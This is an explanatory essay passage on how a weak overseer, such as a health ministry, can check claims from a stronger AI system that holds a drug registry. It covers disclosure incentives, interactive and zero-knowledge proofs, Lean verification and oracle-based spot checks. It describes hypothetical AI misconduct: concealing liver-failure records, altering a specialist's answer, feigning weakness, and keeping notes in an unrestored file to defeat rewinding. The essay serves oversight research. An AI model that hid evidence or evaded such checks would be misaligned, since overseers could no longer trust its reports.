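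Confidentiality, which Surgisphere cited, can also be an excuse, but sometimes disclosure does harm the holder. Kartik and colleagues mention a drinks maker that would give away its recipe by listing its ingredients. Suppose the ministry knows for certain that the company has the file, but showing it would hurt the company as much as losing ten points of score. Then the company withholds any score below 20.

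Penalties for concealment have the opposite effect. In January 2015 the American road-safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years, an example Kartik and colleagues take from the *New York Times*. In the case with a 50% chance of a file, a penalty worth ten points would lower the cut-off from about 41 to about 32. Such a penalty deters concealment only if the regulator sometimes discovers it, perhaps through an auditor or a whistleblower.

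### Choosing what to investigate

A company can also mislead the ministry while reporting every result honestly, by choosing which tests to run. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this in their 2011 paper "Bayesian Persuasion", using the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty, and the prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The prosecutor chooses the investigation and has to report whatever it finds. With no investigation, the judge convicts nobody, because each defendant is only 30% likely to be guilty. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 who are guilty.

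The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then 50% likely to be guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict. The prosecutor gets 60 convictions, though only 30 of the defendants are guilty. No investigation could produce more, because at least half of those convicted must be guilty.

The judge knows how the investigation works and reasons perfectly, yet its evidence doesn't reduce the number of mistakes she makes. It leads her to wrongly convict 30 innocent people, whereas without it she would wrongly acquit 30 guilty ones.

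The registry could do the same with the length of a study. Suppose 30 of every 100 new drugs are safe, and the ministry approves any drug that is at least 50% likely to be safe. The company proposes to follow patients for 30 days. All the safe drugs pass, and so do 30 of the 70 harmful ones, because their damage takes longer to show. Half of the 60 drugs that pass are safe, so the ministry approves all 60. To prevent this, the ministry has to choose the study's length itself, or at least refuse a length that lets so many harmful drugs through.

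All this assumes the company commits to one study and publishes the result. Kamenica (2019) thinks full commitment fits most of the institutions economists apply the model to better than weaker commitment does. I doubt it is the better fit for an AI system that has all the data, because such a system could run a study in private with almost no effort.

Suppose the company tries three unrelated short studies and shows the ministry only the best result. A harmful drug has a 3/7 chance of passing each study, so it passes at least one about 81% of the time. About 87 of the 100 drugs would then arrive with a good result, and only 35% of those would be safe. The ministry would approve all of those drugs unless it knew about the extra studies, in which case it would reject them all. Medical regulators deal with this by having researchers register trials before running them, and the ministry could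 require the same of the registry's analyses.

### Rivals who hold the same evidence

The ministry can be much less suspicious than it has had to be so far if two parties with opposite interests hold the same evidence, a case Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied in 1986. Suppose the drug's maker and a competitor both have full copies of the registry. The maker will show any record that favours the drug, and the competitor will show any record that counts against it. Even a ministry that naively believes whatever verified evidence it sees would then reach the right answer.

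Consulting two parties can help even when nobody can verify what they say. In *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, Hu and Sobel (2018) note that full disclosure is a possible equilibrium in that case if both parties have identical information. When evidence is verifiable, they say, a single source is enough only under strong assumptions about what it wants, and more sources generally help.

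But rivals rarely hold identical evidence. In a model by Kartik and colleagues, each party draws its own information. If messages cost nothing, each party discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone, so competition doesn't make either of them more open. The ministry still gains because it hears from two sources.

When disclosure is costly, adding a second source makes the first disclose less. Suppose a company has a fairly good result that is only just worth the expense of publishing. If it stays quiet, the ministry will think worse of the drug than the company does. But the company expects any further evidence to move the ministry, on average, toward the company's own view. It therefore expects a second source, even one that wants the drug banned, to correct some of the ministry's pessimism, so it can save the expense of publishing. The ministry can end up worse informed than it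 was with one source, and the authors take this as a warning about arguments for adversarial procedures in litigation.

If concealment is penalized, then by the same reasoning both sources reveal more. The company is then tempted to hide a result worse than the ministry would guess from silence. It expects the other source to lower that guess toward the truth, so it gains less by hiding the result. The ministry would therefore do well to have penalties in place before it seeks a second source.

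None of this is possible if one system holds all the records. The drug's competitor may be eager to embarrass the maker, but it has no evidence to show. The ministry again has to interpret what a single holder leaves out, which requires knowing what information the holder has and what its goals are. If the system is dominant, the ministry may also be using it to interpret those omissions. Debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, is partly an attempt to create an opponent where none exists.

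### A shared goal is not enough

Information can stay hidden even when the parties' interests do not conflict. In the oversight game that Tong analyses, the AI system and the supervisor share a goal, and a warehouse robot example shows how the harm still occurs.

The robot proposes to fetch an item from a high shelf at speed. If the shelf is sound, this is worth 430 to the operator, and if a bracket is broken, it costs her 840. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is broken. The operator can't see the sensor readings and puts the chance of a broken bracket at 30%. To her the proposal looks worth

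0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49

so she would let the robot proceed. She would step in only if she thought the chance was above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

The robot can ask for her attention, at a loss of 100. But she treats a request as routine and decides on her prior estimate alone, so asking would change nothing. The robot therefore doesn't ask, and the load comes down.

Suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then infers from a request that the bracket is broken, and she stops the robot whatever she thought before. The robot isn't sure she minds falling loads, since some operators in the model would accept the retrieval either way. Asking is better than not asking if the chance that she minds is above 100/840, or about 12%. In the example the chance is 50%, and this arrangement yields an average of 96 more per proposal than never asking.

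The region of avoidable harm covers every case in which the operator puts the hazard at 34% or less while the robot puts the chance that she minds above 12%. Better sensors would not shrink this region, but a more meaningful alarm would, and Tong suggests making requests scarce so that they carry information. The same applies to the registry, where the ministry will learn little from a flag on this drug if the system flags a thousand drugs a month.

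Over repeated rounds, the operator can also learn from accidents. In the example, a broken shelf drops or topples something 90% of the time and a sound one never does, so the first accident proves the shelf is broken. In general, the expected number of rounds depends on how much her belief has to change and how much she learns from each outcome. The ministry would learn very slowly about a drug that causes ten liver failures among half a million users. Alternatively, the robot could make a request it expects her to ignore, so that she takes its next one seriously. Tong shows that a fixed policy of this kind can do better than never asking, but does not work out the best policy over many rounds.

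### Where the models fit AI badly

Most of these models assume that the ministry knows what the holder wants. That assumption is reasonable for a company that earns a fee on each prescription, but much less so for an AI system whose aims came from a training process that nobody fully understands.

Unravelling is much weaker when the ministry doesn't know the system's aims, even if it is sure the system has the file. Suppose the ministry thinks it equally likely that the system wants the score to look high or low. A system that wants it to look high hides every score below 50, and one that wants it to look low hides every score above 50. The ministry then learns nothing about the score from silence, so its best guess stays at 50, and half of all results are never revealed.

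Economists have begun to model this kind of doubt. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, treats an AI agent's objective, abilities, beliefs and access to information as things the agent may know and its designer may not. The paper builds on work by Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in which a capable system can pretend to be weak but a weak one can't necessarily pretend to be capable. So if the registry system finds a rare side effect in a test, the ministry learns that the system can find such things, but if it finds nothing, the ministry doesn't know whether the system was unable to or didn't try.

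Incentives may also fail to affect the system that holds the evidence. If a fine worked on Honda, it did so because Honda loses money when it pays one. A fine on the company that operates the registry gives it a reason to search for what its system has left out, but the company may not know how to find it. Whether the system itself responds to the fine depends on how the company trains it.

An AI system can also be wrong without wanting anything from the ministry. Suppose one large hospital records liver failure under an unusual code, and the system has learned to ignore that code as noise. It would report that the drug is safe, show every file it considers relevant and flag nothing. The ministry would find no reason for suspicion in the system's motives, and a penalty for concealment would not change the report, because the system has, as far as it can tell, concealed nothing. The ministry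 would find the mistake only by testing the safety claim, for instance by asking that hospital how many of its patients had liver failure.

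## Claims that can be checked by proof

The ministry can check a claim without calling a hospital or knowing anything about the system's motives if the claim comes with a proof that a much weaker party can test. The system may be far better than the ministry at finding the answer, but that doesn't help it make a wrong answer pass the test.

### Checking a product without redoing it

Much of statistics relies on multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices, A and B, combines a row of A with a column of B. If both have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the usual method takes a trillion multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check somebody else's answer that is much faster than redoing the multiplication.

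Suppose the system claims that the product is C. The ministry tosses a coin for each column of C and writes the results as a list of 0s and 1s, called r. It multiplies B by r, then A by the result, and compares the answer with C times r. If C is correct, the two always agree.

Here is a small example, with semicolons between the rows:

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), C = (19 22; 43 51)

The last entry of C is wrong, because 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 is 50. Suppose the coins give r = (1, 1). Then

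B × r = (5 + 6, 7 + 8) = (11, 15)

A × (11, 15) = (11 + 30, 33 + 60) = (41, 93)

C × r = (19 + 22, 43 + 51) = (41, 94)

The results differ, so C is wrong. With r = (1, 0), both sides would have been (19, 43) and the ministry would have missed the mistake. Two of the four possible lists, (1, 1) and (0, 1), expose it.

At least half of the possible lists expose a mistake in a matrix of any size. Suppose column 7 of C contains an error. The lists can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only in their seventh entry. Changing that entry from 0 to 1 adds column 7 of C to one side of the comparison and the correct column 7 to the other. Those columns differ, so the two sides can't agree for both lists, and at least one list in each pair exposes the error.

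A single trial therefore misses a wrong answer with probability at most 1/2, and the probability that 20 trials all miss it is less than one in a million. For the large matrices, 20 trials take about 6 billion multiplications, under 1% of the number needed to compute the product.

The ministry must keep its coin tosses secret until the system has handed over C, since a system that knew r could choose errors that r doesn't reveal. The ministry also needs A and B. If those tables contain false patient data, the test won't detect it, because it checks only the multiplication.

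### Questioning a stronger party

Freivalds' test needs only one message from the system, but checking some other claims takes several rounds of questions and answers. Suppose an inspector has two white tablets that look identical to her, and an AI system with a better camera claims that they differ. She shows it both and calls them left and right. Then she hides them, tosses a coin to decide which one to hold up, and asks the system which it is. She repeats this 20 times. If the tablets differ in a way the camera can detect, the system is right every time. If they are identical, it can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. A run of 20 correct answers can therefore convince the inspector that the tablets differ, even though she cannot see the difference herself.

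This is an interactive proof. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe it as an exchange between a powerful but untrusted prover, here the AI system, and a weak verifier, here the inspector. It must satisfy two conditions:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts it with high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts it with only a small probability, whatever the prover does.

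Soundness covers every strategy the prover could use, including ones the verifier would never think of, so the prover's greater intelligence doesn't matter.

The theorem IP = PSPACE, which Adi Shamir published in 1992, establishes how much can be checked this way. IP is the set of yes-or-no questions for which a verifier with limited time can check a "yes" through an interactive proof. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no questions that a computer with limited memory could answer, however long it took. ("Limited" means that the time or memory needed doesn't grow too quickly as the problem gets bigger.) By the theorem, the two sets are the same. For instance, a verifier can find out whether the first player can force a win in a complicated board game of limited length, even though the verifier could never search through all the ways the game might go.

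Roughly, the prover answers questions about a series of equations, each simpler than the last, at points the verifier picks at random. A false answer almost always forces the prover to give another false answer at the next step. The last equation is simple enough for the verifier to work out herself, so she can detect a false answer there.

The theorem does not limit the prover's work, so an honest prover might need an impossibly large computer. Later protocols keep the prover's work feasible and the verifier's work much smaller. According to Chen and colleagues, some are already widely used, although these are secure only against a cheating prover with limited computing power.

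Proof requires a claim with an exact mathematical meaning, such as "this program, run on these records, gives 2.1%". "The drug is safe" is not precise enough to prove in this way. Proofs about computations that query the outside world need further assumptions.

### What Lean checks

Mathematicians' proofs are harder to check because they are written for people and leave out many steps. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which someone writes out a theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so nobody has to trust the mathematician or AI model that found the proof.

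A user still has to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. These are fairly small worries, because other people can write their own kernels and run the same proof through them. In 2026 the developers of Lean announced a public benchmark for comparing such checkers. A reader can also search the files for extra axioms or for the keyword "sorry", which lets an author leave a gap in a proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the company noze's review of one release, reports no such gaps in the main files and only the three standard axioms.

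It is easier to make a mistake in stating the theorem. As noze points out, the kernel guarantees only that the statement written in Lean has been proved, so a bad translation of the original claim produces no error message.

Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives zero. Suppose the registry system uses them in a proof that expected deaths minus observed deaths equals zero. With 400 expected deaths and 900 observed ones, 400 − 900 = 0 is a correct theorem, and the kernel would accept the proof. A reader who didn't know this convention could take it as proof that the drug killed nobody and would not notice that the theorem is compatible with 500 extra deaths.

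### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow that obeys them can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 AI agents produced the proof, and that another model then took 17 hours to formalize it in Lean.

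The blow-up requires an outside force that pushes the fluid in a very particular way. The official problem allows this, but most specialists had wanted to know what happens without a force. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, told Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the Clay problem is settled but the most important one is not. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) proves that a flow with certain key properties of OpenAI's cannot blow up if the force is analytic, a strict kind of smoothness. A zero force is analytic, so the same construction can't answer the question without a force. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed this gap, because the formal statement was a fair version of the official problem, which was broader than the question most specialists cared about.

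The written proof, which is 166 pages long, has a separate problem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that it differs from the Lean version. They first give a simple example of how this can happen. They wrote a bad proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked ChatGPT to turn this proof into Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors, which Lean accepted. Someone who had written the bad proof by mistake might well have concluded that Lean had approved it.

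In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma controls a function by using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean version needs five, so it proves less. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code differ in both a bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it does matter to anyone who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper, because Lean may never have checked that lemma.

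Mathematicians seem to have accepted the result, though understanding it has taken longer. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported in September that they believed the proof was correct but had learned very little from it. By November, Lei and Ren, two mathematicians at Fudan University, had rewritten it as a two-part account for human readers. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026) claims no original contribution, but it works through the construction in detail and handles some steps differently. Such a check is better evidence that the written argument is correct than a paper like *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026), which uses OpenAI's solution to prove something new.

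### A million lines on Yang–Mills theory

On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that it has a sound mathematical basis. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists reviewed the work and declared itself satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the Lean version, about a million lines long, matched the problem. The committee said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

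Having a computer check the proof while reviewers check the statement is sensible, as long as the reviewers get the statement right. In this case, that took some effort. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's own account, reports that OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory, though it would still have passed a computer check. The physicists wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

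Even the stronger version is disputed. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, points out in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem excludes "weak existence", in which a proof shows that some limiting theory exists but does not establish enough of its properties. He says OpenAI's proof is of this kind and that calling it part of the prize problem is misleading. He does not dispute that the Lean proof is valid. The disagreement is over the theorem's significance, which people have to settle by reading it. On 25 November the committee released the rest of OpenAI's material, marked as unassessed.

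### The 722 manuscripts

The largest release has been checked much less. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of related results, after giving its model about 4,000 problems. Only about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. Readers can easily miss a sign error in a long written proof, but Lean would normally reject the incorrect step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI revised another 14, in some cases to repair a proof.

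Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (29 November 2026) still reports only three withdrawals. The number probably reflects how few people have read the manuscripts more than how good they are. Nobody seems to have published a count of the unformalized results that an expert has worked through and confirmed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

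In her article for The Conversation's *Matematicalipse?*, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, reports that she asked ChatGPT and its answer described at least one of the prominent results as a serious hallucination. That answer might be right, but somebody would have to check it too.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. These failures hardly matter for a theorem with a Lean proof, because a valid proof is just as valid after 4,000 attempts as after one. They matter a great deal for the manuscripts without a Lean proof, because if the model often produces convincing but wrong proofs, readers should be more suspicious of those that nobody has examined.

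### Proofs about private records

The ministry may want a result from registry records that the law forbids it to see. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. The tablet test is zero-knowledge if the inspector follows the rules. She already knows which tablet she is holding up, so she learns from the system's correct answers only that it can tell the tablets apart.

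For the registry, the system would first publish a short fingerprint computed from all ten million records. Changing even one record would change the fingerprint, so publishing it would commit the system to a dataset that nobody else has seen. The ministry would then publish a program that compares deaths among users of the blood-pressure drug with deaths among similar non-users. The system would run the program and give the ministry the result and a proof that the program produces this result on the fingerprinted data.

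The system can no longer misreport the output, or drop some patients for one analysis and bring them back for the next. The ministry should write its program after the system publishes the fingerprint, because otherwise the system could doctor the data to suit the program.

But the proof doesn't show that the data are true or complete. If the system deletes the ten liver failures before it makes the fingerprint, it can give a valid proof that no user of the drug had liver failure. It could also add patients who don't exist.

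*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) defines the privacy guarantee to mean that the verifier learns nothing beyond what the claim itself reveals, but a claim can reveal a lot. If the ministry asks how many users died in a village where only one person takes the drug, the answer discloses whether that person died.

Some proofs of this kind concern the AI model instead of the data. Chiesa and colleagues cite work on proving that a particular language model produced a particular answer. The ministry could use such a proof to check that the company hadn't switched to a cheaper model, but the answer could still be wrong.

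Unlike Freivalds' test, the fingerprint also depends on an assumption about the system's ability. It commits the system to one dataset only if the system can't find two with the same fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with modern methods, but nobody has proved it impossible, and a system far ahead of human mathematicians might find one. In October, OpenAI also claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. Fingerprints don't rely on that hypothesis, but they rely on a similar belief about what is hard to compute.

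Hospitals can help catch missing and invented records. A standard way of making the fingerprint lets the system prove that a given record is included, using about 24 short codes for a registry of this size. A hospital that treated a liver failure could ask for that proof, and the system couldn't supply it if it had left the record out before making the fingerprint. Hospitals could also digitally sign every record they send. The ministry's program could then reject unsigned records, so the system couldn't invent patients without a hospital's signing key. The ministry would still have to trust the hospitals to sign only genuine records.

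Even then, the system's claim could be wrong because of the large hospital that records liver failure under an unusual code. The dataset would include all of the hospital's records, with valid signatures, but a program that looked only for the usual code would count none of those liver failures. The system could still prove that it had run the program correctly.

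## Claims that depend on facts outside the proof

A proof can only start from facts that somebody supplies, so a health ministry could not use one to find out how many liver failures a hospital had treated. Much of what people want to know about a drug depends on outside information from hospitals, laboratory tests or doctors.

Computer scientists call such a source an oracle. Anyone can query an oracle, but nobody can inspect how it arrives at its answers. A database, an experiment or a person can be an oracle. Once a claim depends on one, many of the guarantees of interactive proofs no longer hold. Researchers have found several ways to restore them, each of which requires an extra assumption.

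### Questions an oracle cannot answer

Suppose 10,000 users of the blood-pressure drug have fallen seriously ill. The registry system sends each case to a panel of specialists, who answer yes or no on whether the drug was to blame. The system then reports a conclusion based on the 10,000 answers. The ministry can put any of the cases to the panel itself, but the specialists have time to answer only about 60 for it.

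The questioning method behind Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, would help the ministry, but it can't be applied to a specialist's judgment. The method turns a computation into equations, where yes becomes 1, no becomes 0, and "A and B" becomes A × B. The verifier's random points include some where A is, say, 17. This works for an ordinary program because anyone can read its steps and rewrite them as equations. But a specialist can only judge real patients, so she can't give an answer for one whose jaundice equals 17.

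A result about proofs "relativises" if it remains true when everyone involved can consult an oracle, whatever the oracle is. Shamir's theorem does not relativise. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, hold that an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, and Chen and colleagues start from this view. The reason is that oversight of AI often depends on human judgement, which people can use to answer questions about a case but can't write out as equations. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, add that nobody knows what future AI systems will be able to do, which makes results that hold for any oracle more attractive.

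This rule of thumb has exceptions. A ministry that only wants to check a matrix multiplication can use Freivalds' test without considering oracles.

### One false answer in 10,000

In 2025 Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no relativising method lets a checker verify every computation that queries an oracle while asking the oracle far fewer questions than the computation does. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) points out that this holds even if the checker can question the prover over many rounds, and even if a cheating prover has limited computing power.

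Suppose the panel of specialists blamed the drug for one of the 10,000 illnesses, but the system changed that answer from yes to no and reported that the drug caused none. Apart from that change, its work was correct, so it can give a valid proof that its conclusion follows from the altered answers. The ministry can catch the change only by asking the panel about that one case. If it picks 60 cases at random, it has a 0.6% chance of including that case. For a 95% chance, it would have to ask about 9,500 cases, repeating nearly all the work itself.

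Debate between two AI systems avoids this obstacle by assuming that one of them is honest. The other methods use a single system and make different assumptions.

### Conclusions that survive a few errors

Suppose the system reports instead that the drug caused fewer than half of the illnesses, when the panel actually blamed it for 5,500. To get below half, the system must change at least 501 answers. Each case that the ministry picks at random then has more than a 5% chance of exposing the fraud. The chance that all 60 checks miss is less than

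0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

so the ministry catches the system at least 95% of the time.

A computation is robust if its result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. If it can survive errors in a share ε of the answers, the chance that q random checks all miss a false result is at most (1 − ε)^q. This bound doesn't depend on the total number of answers, so the ministry would still need only about 60 checks if it had ten million cases instead of 10,000.

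In July 2026, Chen and colleagues turned this observation into several protocols. In the simplest, the system lists every question it asked and every answer it received, and publishes a short fingerprint of the list. It then proves that it knows a list with this fingerprint that leads to the reported result. The ministry chooses cases at random only after receiving this proof. The system must then reveal the entries for those cases, and the ministry puts the same questions to the panel and compares the answers. Without the fingerprint, the system could wait to see which cases the ministry chose and tell the truth only about those.

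The questions also need checking when one depends on the answer to another, as when a doctor orders a second test because of the result of the first. A false early answer could lead the system to ask the wrong questions later, even if it reports their answers accurately. The proof therefore has to show that each question follows from the answers before it.

Whether a result is robust depends on the true answers, which the ministry doesn't know. If the panel had blamed the drug for 5,010 illnesses, the system could get below half by changing 11 answers, and 60 checks would catch it only about 6% of the time. The ministry can therefore require the reported number to be well below half. If the system reports 4,000 yeses and 60 checks find nothing wrong, the ministry can be fairly confident that fewer than 500 answers are false, and so that the true number is below 4,500, which is still under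 half.

Many important claims have no such margin. Chen and colleagues hope to reduce the work of checking, among other tasks, a long contract drafted by an AI model. One bad clause can ruin a contract, and checking 60 passages and finding nothing wrong shows only that probably no more than 5% of the passages are bad. Rare side effects pose a similar problem. If ten of the half-million users suffer liver failure and the system reports none, the ministry must check about 130,000 patients' files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. At five minutes a file, that would take six people one year.

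The same authors suggest making fragile tasks robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This should work when a result depends on one difficult judgement, because the system would have to falsify most of the repeated answers. It doesn't help much when any one of thousands of judgements could change the result. With three specialists on each of the 10,000 cases, the system would have to change two of the 30,000 answers. Sixty random checks would catch a changed answer 0.4% of the time, which is even worse than before. It is still an open question which realistic tasks are robust enough.

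### Making one error show up everywhere

Another method from Chen and colleagues works even when the result depends on every fact. It requires the oracle's answers to fit a low-degree polynomial, a formula built from small powers of x, such as x² − 4x + 4.

Suppose three facts have the values 1, 0 and 1. The formula (x − 2)² gives these values at x = 1, 2 and 3. If the system changes the third fact to 0, the simplest formula that fits becomes (x − 2)(x − 3)/2. The true and altered formulas agree only at x = 1 and x = 2. At x = 10, for example, they give 64 and 28. A checker who asks for the value at a random point will therefore almost certainly notice the change, even though two of the three facts are correct. In the full protocol, the system commits to its formulas before the checker picks a point, and the checker needs to ask the oracle only one question.

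But somebody has to know the true value at x = 10, which isn't one of the three facts. Anyone with a full copy of a database can calculate it, but a specialist can't, for the same reason she can't diagnose a patient whose jaundice is 17. Only the registry system has all of the registry's data, so the ministry would have to get the correct value from the system it was trying to check.

### Rewinding the AI system

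The fingerprint stops the system from changing its answers after the ministry reveals what it will check. If the prover is an AI model, the checker may be able to get the same protection by erasing the model's memory of each question before asking the next. In the method that Guan and colleagues published in October 2026, the checker saves a snapshot of the model's state and restores it after each question. The model answers each question without any record of the others, so it can't adapt its answers to them.

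This needs no cryptography, and the guarantee holds no matter how much computing power the model has. That may turn out to be valuable. The paper mentions an AI-generated result, still under review, that would allow a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

To measure the work required, the researchers used pictures of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small image classifier that used only six pixels of a picture at a time and was right 59% of the time. The computation ran it on many sets of six pixels from the same picture and tested whether most of its guesses matched a given digit. As the number of sets rose from 256 to about 67 million, the number of times the checker queried the classifier stayed at around 76. The chance of accepting a wrong result was below one in a trillion. However, the prover took about 60 times as long as the plain computation at the larger sizes.

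The number of questions stayed low because the task was very robust. A cheating prover would have had to falsify about 30% of the classifier's answers to change the result. The experiment used 50 pictures selected because a small version of the task was already fairly robust for them, and the reported runs used honest provers. The experiment is good evidence of how many questions a robust task requires, but it doesn't show how many real tasks are robust.

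Rewinding also requires the checker to control the machine that the model runs on. If the model can write notes to a file that the checker doesn't restore, it can remember the earlier questions and the guarantee fails. An AI company could meet this condition while training its own model, but the ministry could meet it for a registry system on a company's servers only if the company handed over control of the machine.

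### Answers signed at the source

The ministry wouldn't have to ask the panel anything if the specialists signed their answers. A digital signature is a code that only the owner of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Chiesa and colleagues have the oracle sign each question together with its answer. The system then proves that it holds signed answers to all the questions and that they lead to the reported result. It would have to forge a signature to change even one yes to a no. The method therefore works for the claim that the drug caused none of the 10,000 illnesses, for which spot checks are nearly useless.

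A laboratory could sign its measurements in the same way, and secure hardware could sign what a database returns. The ministry has to trust these signers, as it does hospitals that sign their records, and the signers must keep their keys secret. The signers also receive every question, so the patients or companies involved have to trust them with what the questions reveal.

A valid signature shows where an answer came from but doesn't show that it is true. If a specialist signs a wrong diagnosis, the system can use it in a valid proof. An answer can also go out of date. Goldwasser and Kalai suggest including the database version in the question, since otherwise the system could present a death count that a hospital signed in January as if it were from June.

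### Proofs that grow with the data

The registry receives new records every day, and yesterday's proof doesn't cover them. In November 2026, Goldwasser and Kalai showed how a prover can update a short proof after each step of a computation that consults an oracle, without going back over the earlier steps. Either the result must be robust or the oracle must sign its answers. Both versions also assume that a mathematical problem called Learning with Errors is hard to solve.

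In the version for robust results, the checker needs a secret key that conceals which answers it will examine. The authors explain why with a majority vote. Suppose the ministry publishes a fixed checking procedure, and the system can work out that it will read the panel's answers to 60 particular cases. If the specialists said yes in those 60 cases and no in the other 9,940, the system could claim that most of the answers were yes and pass the check. (The ministry could avoid this by choosing its cases at random after the system has committed itself, but then every new checker would have to question the system again.)

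An auditor who has the secret key can check a result herself, but the public can't repeat her check unless she gives the key away. Anyone can check a proof based on signed answers without a secret key and without contacting the source, even if the source no longer exists.

Updating a proof also makes robustness harder, because every intermediate result that the system certifies has to be robust. A single error makes a running total of 3,012 yeses after 6,000 cases wrong, even though the verdict that most of the answers are yes may still be correct after 500 errors.

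### Checking a secret

A zero-knowledge proof can confirm the result of a computation on private records. Chiesa and colleagues proved in October 2026 that this is not possible in general when the claim also depends on an oracle, even if checking the proof takes more work than the computation itself.

One of their examples is a company with a drug molecule that an AI system has designed. The company wants to convince a business partner that the molecule passes certain laboratory tests without revealing the molecule's structure, which is a trade secret. The partner could run the tests itself if it had a sample, but it could also analyse the sample to learn the structure.

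The proof represents a simplified version of this as a table. Each possible molecule has a row, each test has a column, and an entry is 0 if the molecule passes the test. The company claims to know a row that is all zeros. The partner can look up any entry, but only by naming the molecule.

Suppose the company is honest. One row of the table is all zeros, and the company convinces the partner that it knows such a row. Now suppose the company is dishonest and no row is all zeros. It can pick a row at random, pretend that every entry in it is 0, and send the partner the same messages the honest company would. The two tables differ only in that row. If the partner never looks at that row, it receives the same evidence in both cases and must reach the same verdict, so it either believes the dishonest company or rejects the honest one. To look at the row, the partner must know which molecule to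 name, so any partner that reliably gets the right answer has learned the secret.

The argument assumes that test results are like independent coin tosses. With 20 tests, the table has 2²⁰ rows, or about a million, and each row has about a one-in-a-million chance of being all zeros. About 37% of such tables have no row of zeros, so the partner can't assume that a good molecule exists. Real test results have patterns, since similar molecules often behave alike. The theorem rules out a method that would work for all claims, but some particular claims may be easier to check in secret.

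A second AI system arguing against the company would not solve the problem. If it knew the molecule, it could tell the partner, and if it didn't, it would have to look up the same row to find the fraud. The company can solve the problem by having a laboratory test the molecule and sign the results. It then proves to the partner that it has signed passes for every test, without revealing which molecule they belong to. This keeps the molecule secret from the partner, though the laboratory still knows it.

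### When the holder answers for the oracle

Robustness, polynomials and rewinding all reduce the number of questions the ministry has to ask, but not to zero. The ministry must still be able to consult the oracle or trust whoever signs the oracle's answers. This is probably the most important assumption for the registry, and a holder with exclusive control of the data rules out both options.

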